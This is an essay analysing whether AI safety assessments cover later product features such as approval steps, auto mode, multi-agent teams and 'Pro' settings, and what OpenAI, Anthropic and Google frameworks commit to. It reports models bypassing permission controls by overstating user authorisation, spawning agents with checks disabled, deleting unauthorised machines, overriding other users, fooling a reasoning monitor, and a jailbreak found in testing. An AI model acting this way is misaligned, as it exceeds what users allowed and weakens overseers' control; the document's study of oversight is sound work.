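An approval step works only if the agent stops to ask and the person notices what is wrong. OpenAI tested the first condition and found that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about the same as the two versions of Operator. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

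The second part, the share of harmful requests that users reject, is harder to measure. The overall approval rate doesn't show it, because most requests are harmless and users should approve them. If an agent asks before 91% of harmful actions and its user rejects half of those requests, the approval step stops only about 46% of the harmful actions.

ChatGPT agent had another check for sensitive sites such as email and banking, called Watch Mode, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The model was trained to ask for confirmation, but Watch Mode was software, so OpenAI could relax it without changing the model. Users would then have less time to notice a mistake, even if the agent asked for confirmation as often as before.

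The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no person intervened between the models' actions. Anthropic later found that the classifiers used in auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and that the cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated, an error that any reviewer relying on an agent's own account can repeat.

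Auto mode therefore has a mixed record as a substitute for human approval. It stopped every attack in the browser test, but it would have missed one of three serious incidents, and three cases are too few to estimate a rate. The coding tests with Shade included the probes but not the reviewing model, so they don't measure auto mode's full protection in Claude Code. None of these tests compared the reviewing model with a person doing the same job, so they don't show whether it does better or worse than a tired developer.

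Agents can also bypass permission controls. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around faulty ones, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. The model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but that could still mean nearly 100 in every million.

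### When one agent becomes a team

Some products now divide a job among several agents running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model still behaves safely in this setup by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Each arrangement was run about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

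In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program treated only those 27 and discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between missing more cases and exceeding the budget.

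Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. They missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The second task was a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but this time Mythos Preview lost the least, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. A good result for a single agent, or even for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will handle a new task.

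Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer built one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the gap shrank by 84% and was no longer statistically significant. For the recommender, the same behaviours consistently accounted for the gap in only one model. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run ended, which could still have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

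Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including group chats and having agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Even that only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. A similar arrangement worked well for Opus 4.1 when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

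Those agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person but drew on the same limited resource. It used 77 purpose-built scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. In each, it compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team of separate agents.

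The teams usually did worse than a single coordinator, and sometimes much worse. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator and 7% for agents that couldn't send messages. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

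GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer that looked only at total output might have mistaken the interference for an improvement.

In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude teams. A Claude model identified those claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not show that the overrides or unsupported claims caused the teams' poor results.

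In the clinic scenarios where facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.2% of cases and the Opus 5 coordinator in 84.6%. But Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other and relied on the calendar and shared patient notes, so more communication is not always safer. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

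For group orders, the most useful change was a small piece of software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Without it, agents often checked out before receiving a message that a colleague had already sent. The researchers reran cases in which Claude teams had failed to honour a user's request. With Opus 5, 73.1% of the failed runs succeeded when the block was added, compared with 45.5% when they were repeated unchanged. Letting only one lead agent check out helped no more than repeating the run.

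## Does a model's safety assessment already cover its features?

A developer that adds a feature to a released model can point out that it has already tested the model and that the model hasn't changed. Written out in full, this coverage argument runs as follows:

1. Before release, the developer drew out the model's abilities with settings and scaffolds at least as strong as the feature.
2. The relevant risks depend on what the system is able to do.
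3. The safeguards work as well with the feature as without it.
4. The original assessment therefore covers the feature, and the developer needs no new one.

Which premise matters most depends on the result of the original assessment. If the developer judged the model to be below a capability threshold and released it without special safeguards, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise, because a feature could lift the system over the threshold without those safeguards in place. If the developer already treats the model as above the threshold, some extra ability changes little until it reaches the next threshold, and the third premise matters more.

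The argument also assumes that the weights are the same, and product names don't reliably indicate whether they are. Google's Deep Think sounded like a setting but had new training. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users a slider for how much effort the model puts into a response, along with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Its coding product, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI covered the August versions in a separate card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which uses the month to distinguish them from the July version.

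### Testing at full strength

The best support for the first premise is the elicitation rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers are supposed to use "the highest-capability tier of system settings", the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning. A model set up this way for testing should be more capable than the same model with most features the company adds later.

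How a test scores refusals can determine whether a model falls above or below the expert baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63% before any adjustment for refusals and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

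OpenAI also defines some thresholds by what a model can do with tools. For example, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers can't rule that out unless they give the model tools. If they test it properly with tools, giving customers a terminal later should not move the model over the threshold.

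But the framework's next paragraph limits how far anyone can rely on the rule. Because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the abilities that may emerge in real use. The best scaffold in April may be ordinary by December. OpenAI says it allows for this uncertainty and reassesses its tests as needed.

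A lower bound can still support the coverage argument if the model scores far enough below the threshold. Let *m* be the score in testing, *T* the score at which concern begins, and *d* the most that the feature could plausibly add. The original result covers the feature if *m* + *d* < *T*. On one test of DNA design, GPT-5.5 beat a freely available design tool about 14% of the time, and OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%. A feature would have to add about 66 percentage points to reach that threshold. If the model had scored 78%, a gain of two points would have been enough.

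Developers rarely know *d* in advance. In AISI's comparison of benchmarks, extra computation alone added between 0.3 and about 12 percentage points. Testing also stops before a model's performance stops improving. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI let the model use up to 50 million tokens on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and performance was still rising at those limits.

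Applying a safety result from one system to another is less risky when the tested system is the stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a search for Critical hacking ability in Sol, the largest of three models, using a lot of computation and a way of verifying exploits. Sol produced no working critical-severity exploit, and OpenAI applied the result to the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. The same reasoning would cover a low-effort mode of Sol. It isn't infallible, since Terra beat Sol on the 60 biology questions, although OpenAI suspects that the test has become too easy to separate its models reliably. Applying the results to a mode that uses more computation than the tests did is riskier, because the tested system is then the weaker one.

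### The dispute over "Pro"

OpenAI's "Pro" settings use their extra computation in parallel. Outsiders believe the system generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 system card for full safety details because o3-pro used "the same underlying model".

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that a "system card" is supposed to cover more than the model. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results were unlikely to differ much and its staff had better uses for their time, it should say so. He worried that cutting corners would become more dangerous as AI advanced. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, presumed that o3-pro's test results differed from the many in the o3 card and wanted to see them on the same charts. OpenAI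 could have met Brundage's objection with a sentence or two, but meeting Mowshowitz's would have required someone to run the tests.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in its GPT-5 card that August. It called the safety results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro setting, and said it had therefore not rerun those evaluations with parallel computation. It did run its biological tests on Pro, because GPT-5 Thinking was near the High threshold in biology and parallel computation can raise scores. This is the same reasoning as *m* + *d* < *T*, and it is a sensible way to decide what to retest.

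But it doesn't fit the elicitation rule well. If testers should use the highest tier of settings, and Pro is the highest tier on sale, they should test Pro first and use those results as a proxy for the standard setting. OpenAI could reply that its testers use other scaffolds that are just as strong, but it would have to show this for each test.

The dispute resumed in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports biology, hacking and self-improvement results for the Thinking version. Two outside researchers objected that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, yet had no published safety evaluations. They said the same had been true of GPT-5.2 Pro, released the previous December.

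They had noticed the earlier case by accident. While testing another company's model, they ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. The scores were surprisingly high. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools scored around 78%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They found no official results to compare with their own. Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro, so their best guess was that the strongest system for some dual-use biology had been on sale for about two months without published safety tests.

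That is suggestive but weak evidence about the Pro setting itself. It compares two companies' models, one with tools and one without, and the researchers didn't publish a matched run of GPT-5.2 Thinking. LAB-Bench measures skills useful in ordinary research, so a high score doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon.

Readers soon pointed out what OpenAI had said about o3-pro and GPT-5. The researchers corrected their post to acknowledge that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that others had objected before them, and that Pro was probably a scaffold around the Thinking model. They accepted that the strongest "system" might be a better description of Pro than the strongest "model". But they still recommended that an outside team quickly test such releases, because nobody could verify whether GPT-5.4 Pro had needed the kind of extra biology tests that GPT-5 Pro had received.

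OpenAI's defenders mainly replied that it had already tested the weights. If a model is safe to release even to someone who builds a malicious scaffold around it, it should also be safe in OpenAI's own scaffold. An attacker could roughly imitate Pro by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. The imitation would be imperfect because OpenAI doesn't show customers the model's full reasoning.

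This reply is reasonable as a claim about added danger, and it was stronger for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI already treated the Thinking version as High in biology and cybersecurity and had applied the matching safeguards. A somewhat stronger Pro would have changed the classification only if it reached Critical in one of those areas or High in self-improvement. The researchers themselves thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters. But if attackers can build something like Pro, the original tests should include a similar system. The reply also doesn't help people outside OpenAI who use published scores to judge how close AI systems are to dangerous abilities.

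### What OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Pro and later models

In April 2026, OpenAI again described the standard results as strong proxies, but this time it tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Those tests, together with two results from the GPT-5.6 card, allow a direct comparison of the two settings.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Line for concern at the time |
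| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge for biological weapons | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | A rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 |
| DNA design | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Protein binding | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |

In the first row, Pro scored above the expert baseline and the standard setting scored below it. The difference may mean very little, since Pro's 81.67% on 60 questions is 49 correct answers, one more than the baseline of 48. It also had no practical consequence, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But a company that relied on the standard score would have reported a pass, even though the Pro score would have required it to investigate.

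The biochemistry result is a stronger argument for separate testing. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the score by 1.35 points, while switching GPT-5.5 to the Pro setting, with the same weights, raised it by another 6.94, about five times as much. The last two rows support OpenAI's view that standard results are usually good proxies, since both settings were far below the line.

OpenAI didn't run its capture-the-flag hacking challenges on Pro because the standard setting had already reached the top of the scale. Skipping them saves money, but a test that the standard setting has maxed out can't measure how much stronger Pro is. OpenAI did run both settings on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, and each scored slightly higher than earlier models.

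With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began to publish curves showing how performance changes with reasoning effort. These make it much easier to check whether an assessment already covers a higher effort setting. If the curve is flat at the highest effort tested, a slightly stronger setting probably adds little, but if it is steep, another test is needed. The curves are less useful for judging a change in how the system is organised. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* introduced an "ultra" mode that divides work among several agents. One of OpenAI's hacking tests used software that pursued many lines of investigation in parallel, which gives some evidence of ultra's potential hacking ability. It gives little evidence about whether agents working together would neglect safety, as teams of Claude models did when each agent built only one part of a program.

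Less information is available after that. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra would be available on paid plans, but not how OpenAI tested it. Later that month, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so it doesn't always rely on a model's original card to cover later products. It is unclear what OpenAI did about a Pro setting for GPT-6.2. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and no updates for GPT-6.2, but the list is undated and may predate that model.

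People on both sides of the dispute sometimes treated "not published" as if it meant "not tested". The two come apart in most of these cases:

| Setting | What OpenAI published | Whether it tested the setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-pro | A pointer to the o3 card | Not stated there |
| GPT-5 Pro | An explanation and biology results | Biology yes; it did not rerun the other safety evaluations |
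| GPT-5.2 Pro | No safety results that the outside researchers could find | Unknown |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No safety results that the outside researchers could find | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | An explanation and selected results | Some tests yes; capture-the-flag no |

The outside researchers said they would bet significant money that OpenAI hadn't tested GPT-5.4 Pro internally as fully as the Thinking version. They may be right, but they had no direct evidence. OpenAI could settle such questions with little effort by stating in each system card which settings it tested, which it didn't, and why.

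### Risks that ability doesn't determine

The second premise fits some dangers. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, the explanation is about as dangerous in a new app as in the old one. OpenAI wrote its framework for harms of this scale, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An excellent assessment by that standard may not cover the risk that an agent deletes a customer's files.

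What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, although the rates were low. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, Sol seriously circumvented restrictions in 0.25% of tasks.

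OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks. Mowshowitz replied that users increasingly don't, and that such agents are meant to work without supervision. At his rate, 10,000 tasks would produce about 25 serious cases, and an autonomy mode would give a person fewer chances to stop them. Like prompt injection through a connected inbox, this mode would increase the risk without increasing the model's abilities.

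### Safeguards that depend on the product

The third premise also has some support from OpenAI, which expects to reuse many safeguards and to need few new ones for most deployments. Reuse is plausible for a filter that checks answers for dangerous biology, if the new feature's answers also pass through it.

Other safeguards depend directly on the design of the product. In the framework, OpenAI lists several claims a company could use to show that a deployment is safe. One is that the model can't cause harm because it lacks the necessary output channels or means to persist. Tool access could provide those channels, and memory could provide a means to persist. Another claim is that the people with access won't misuse the model, which becomes harder to defend when a preview limited to trusted users opens to everyone. A third is that people and other AI systems will catch harmful actions, but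 an autonomy mode changes who monitors the model.

Some protections have moved out of the model's weights. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained its computer-use models to follow a single policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. It now trains them to follow a policy written in their instructions, part of which outside developers can customise. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because it can correct a bad policy quickly. But a developer can also weaken the policy without changing the model, and OpenAI's published confirmation rates would then have been measured under different instructions. OpenAI's tests of whether earlier models would overwrite users' work also depended on instructions, because it tested and released those models with extra cautionary prompts. A product without those prompts might be less careful than the results suggested.

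Even at launch, testers may not have assessed the exact safeguards that users get. In six hours, AISI developed a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The day after publishing the system card, OpenAI added information about the safeguards for customers who use GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro through their own software. The original card's description of those safeguards was incomplete, although the model hadn't changed.

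### Where the argument succeeds

The argument that a safety assessment already covers a feature is strongest when the feature gives the model fewer resources or tools than it had in testing. Examples are a low-effort mode, a shorter running time, or a plain chat window for a model tested as an agent. The argument also works for a new scaffold or search tool if the testers used one at least as strong, the feature gives the model no new access to accounts or live systems, and the same safeguards apply. It works for a Pro setting on tests where the standard model is far below the risk threshold, or where the testers already used as much computation as Pro does.

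The argument that a model's safety assessment already covers its features is much weaker for memory, access to real accounts, fewer approvals, teams of agents and release to a wider group of users, even if the capability tests were thorough. These features can change who influences the model, what it can damage or who can stop it. The argument fails if a feature removes a safeguard that the original assessment relied on.

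When one premise fails, the developer doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. For a Pro setting, it might rerun only the tests on which the standard model came close to the threshold. For an email connection, it can keep the biology results and should focus on prompt injection and on what the agent does with other people's messages.

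## What company safety frameworks commit to when a deployment changes

A developer that finds a gap in its original assessment must decide whether the gap is large enough to act on, and should base that decision partly on its published safety framework. OpenAI has two such frameworks. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework describes how the company handles the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) announced the latter in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

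Anthropic makes a similar split between its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers legal requirements. It has issued five versions of the policy this year. The latest, version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google's main document is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1.

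### What starts a reassessment

| Framework | Trigger wording | A feature on unchanged weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable" | Can trigger it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined" | Can trigger it, for models under the EU AI Act |
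| Google | A later version with "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Probably doesn't, because there is no new version |
| Anthropic, analysis between reports | A public model that is "significantly more capable" than all those already analysed | Doesn't |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | "every 3-6 months" | Should appear in the next report if it matters to catastrophic risk |

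Of these, only the Preparedness Framework mentions new features by name. Section 3.2 starts with a general test. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already address the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how OpenAI's protections deal with severe risks, and a Capabilities Report contains the test results. OpenAI then gives four examples of deployments that meet the test:

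- frontier models that it plans to release
- agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them
- significant changes in the conditions under which an existing model runs
- updated or distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

The example about changed conditions mentions fine-tuning access, released weights and "significant new features". Fine-tuning and released weights both let outsiders remove the refusals that OpenAI trained into a model, so OpenAI probably meant large changes. A significant new feature counts only if it also makes the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable".

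Suppose OpenAI switched on memory for ChatGPT agent, which it had launched without memory. OpenAI treats limits on what a system can store as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model. If the agent's Safeguards Report relied on the lack of memory, switching memory on would make the report out of date, and section 3.2 would apply.

But OpenAI left memory off to stop attackers from stealing stored information, and a Safeguards Report deals only with severe harm, so it may not discuss that risk. OpenAI could remove a protection that readers of the public system card were relying on, and both internal reports would still apply.

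The example about agents could also cover a deployment feature, because a developer can build a much stronger agent by putting an old model in a new scaffold. The size of the improvement is hard to predict without testing, since Starace found large gaps between scaffolds and METR found almost none. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by requiring only a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, which a company can judge before testing.

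The Frontier Governance Framework has a broader trigger. OpenAI will reassess a model's risks, and then update the Model Report "as appropriate", if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting those risks no longer holds. The framework's three examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, "use or integrations" that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. An email connection is an integration, and opening a preview to all customers changes who uses the model, so either could qualify even if the model is no more capable.

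The EU Code of Practice, which this framework implements, also lists access to additional tools and increased inference compute, but OpenAI's list omits both. They aren't exempt, because OpenAI's list only gives examples, but the omission makes the framework harder to apply to a Pro setting. A critic who wanted a new report on GPT-5.5 Pro would have to argue that the setting was a new use that materially increased risk, rather than cite inference compute directly.

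The update commitment also applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI's framework has no separate test for the substantial modifications that require a new transparency report under California's SB 53, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would treat a change that undermines its European assessment as a substantial modification in California.

Another commitment in the same framework may suit features better than any of these triggers. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its reasons, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For an agent, these conditions might include gaining access to payments or starting to keep notes between sessions. A product team could check a launch against such a list in a few minutes, rather than potentially spending weeks arguing about whether a change is material. OpenAI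 doesn't specifically promise to publish these conditions.

Google's trigger for another assessment is a new version of the model. Google conducts a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that improvement could materially undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

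Google runs the initial check when it finishes a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. Google looks at the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may add some quick tests for dangerous capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had extra training, so it would get this check under the current framework. If Google had instead run several copies of the old Gemini 2.5 Pro weights in parallel, no new training round would have triggered the check.

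Google tries to account for such features in advance by using scaffolding, inference compute and other additions in its tests for dangerous capabilities, so that the results also apply to systems people are likely to build with the model. This coverage argument depends on how well Google predicts those systems. Google may also revise its assessment after release based on incidents and other monitoring. That helps with unexpected problems, but customers are already using the feature by then.

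Of the three companies, Anthropic ties its trigger most closely to the model itself. Between scheduled reports, it promises a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also promises one, within 30 days, if it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Introducing auto mode did not meet either condition, nor did making it the default on existing models.

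One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive people. An agent that already has that ability but works only in a sealed test environment could cross the threshold with the same weights if a company gave it broad access to its servers and came to depend on it. Under its policy, Anthropic could leave that change out of its public analysis until the next scheduled report.

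A test of substantial modification under SB 53 would most naturally appear in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers risks from cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the announcement, Anthropic also calls for a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". The announcement doesn't explain how much a model would have to change to meet that standard, or whether new software around it would count.

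### Who decides

In each of these frameworks, the company decides whether its own change is large enough to matter. OpenAI describes this process in the most detail. When it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. But the framework doesn't specify who first checks a launch or who decides that a case is unclear. A product manager who thinks that connecting the model to customers' email is obviously a minor change might never raise it with the group.

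OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, but neither measure covers a feature that no one brought to the group.

The group's independence is limited too. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision on each launch. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, but only the board can reverse them.

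At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, give final approval to each Risk Report. The officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether a change in safeguards is worth reporting. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the report. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. The trust can also ask for an outside review of all or part of a report.

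Google leaves these decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. In a short paragraph on governance, it mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate concerns.

It is reasonable for a company to decide first whether a change needs a safety assessment. Its staff know what has changed, and no outside body could review the more than twenty changes in a single Claude Code release. But the people with the final say on safety also want the product to launch. Outsiders, who can challenge a published assessment, may never learn that the company decided not to make one.

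### What the company publishes

OpenAI commits less firmly to publishing its assessments than to doing them. In section 5.2 of the Preparedness Framework, it commits to releasing information about its results for "major deployments", including the scope of its testing, the results for each risk area and its reasons for going ahead. For a model above the High threshold, it also commits to releasing information about the safeguards. OpenAI can redact or summarise where necessary, for example to protect its intellectual property, and it sets no deadline for publication.

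The framework doesn't define a "major" deployment. A new feature could therefore meet the test in section 3.2, go through testing and reach the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI could still publish nothing because it considered the launch minor. That would be odd, since a change that makes an internal safety report inapplicable sounds major. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising to publish something about every deployment that meets the test in section 3.2.

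The missing definition also affects the dispute over Pro settings, in which critics wanted separate results for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI could argue that section 3.2 required nothing new because the Thinking version's reports still applied, or that the Thinking card was enough because Pro was part of the same major deployment. The text doesn't clearly rule out either argument.

Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches", but it doesn't promise to do the same for later updates to a Model Report. OpenAI uses the name "Model Report" for both the document it prepares under the EU Code and California's transparency report, so a promise to update the Model Report doesn't guarantee that the public will see the update. OpenAI must publish an explanation of any material change to the framework itself within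 30 days, but there is no such deadline for a material change to a product.

Google's framework contains no general promise to publish assessments. Under the framework, Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google does publish model cards, including the one for Deep Think, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so for new models or new features.

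Anthropic makes the strongest promise to publish, but on a schedule rather than at each launch. It releases a public version of every Risk Report and must disclose each redaction, usually with a brief reason. It treats system cards as a separate practice tied to new models, and its policy has no rule on when a feature requires an updated card.

### Which risks count

A feature can increase a risk substantially without triggering any of these frameworks, because they deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI adds a risk to this list only if it meets five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo in its harm. The harm from an agent forwarding one customer's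 messages to an attacker wouldn't count as severe.

OpenAI tracks long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, as a research topic, but it can still affect a launch. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in one of the three main areas. Adding an autonomy mode to such a model could make its report out of date, though a weaker model with the same mode might not need a report.

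OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework treats hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. If an attacker used a new autonomy mode to cause $2 billion in damage, that would exceed the first dollar threshold but fall far short of the second.

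The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI considers many manipulation risks easier to address with protections around the model, such as monitoring, than with tests before release. If OpenAI is right, features such as memory deserve particular attention, because they can change how a system influences a user over many conversations even if each reply would pass a test.

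Google's framework also covers manipulation, and in April 2026 Google added lower thresholds for some risks that are "significant but not severe". One applies to a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then periodically assesses the misalignment risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. These assessments could catch a new internal use of an unchanged model, such as putting it in charge of security software. But the framework treats a model below the thresholds as an acceptable risk, whatever accounts and tools it can access.

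Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and argues that stealing the weights would therefore be somewhat less damaging. The same reasoning suggests that a company should reassess the risks of accelerating AI research when it connects its models in a new way, even if it hasn't trained a new one.

The focus on capability is common across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It noted that xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more than most. A company can conveniently rerun a benchmark on a model with a new scaffold and compare the scores. Benchmarks are much less useful for a change in permissions, which may not affect the score.

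The same comparison describes NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks as emphasising risks in particular areas of use, rather than only catastrophic risks. That approach fits many deployment features better. For example, it would lead someone assessing an agent for hospital records to consider harm to patients and their data, even if a check against a weapons threshold could reasonably lead to the conclusion that nothing had changed.

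### What periodic reports catch, and how late

Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, are meant to cover everything the company has deployed publicly, whereas a document written for a launch describes one model at one moment. Each report assesses all models that were public on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, and some internal models. Anthropic must describe the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the overall risk.

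Periodic reports are useful for deployment features mainly because they can pick up changes that seem too small to report individually. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test where concern begins at 80, and the company adds six features over several months. Each feature alone would raise the original score by two points, so each looks harmless. If the gains add up, the system now scores 82, and a fresh test of the current system would show this.

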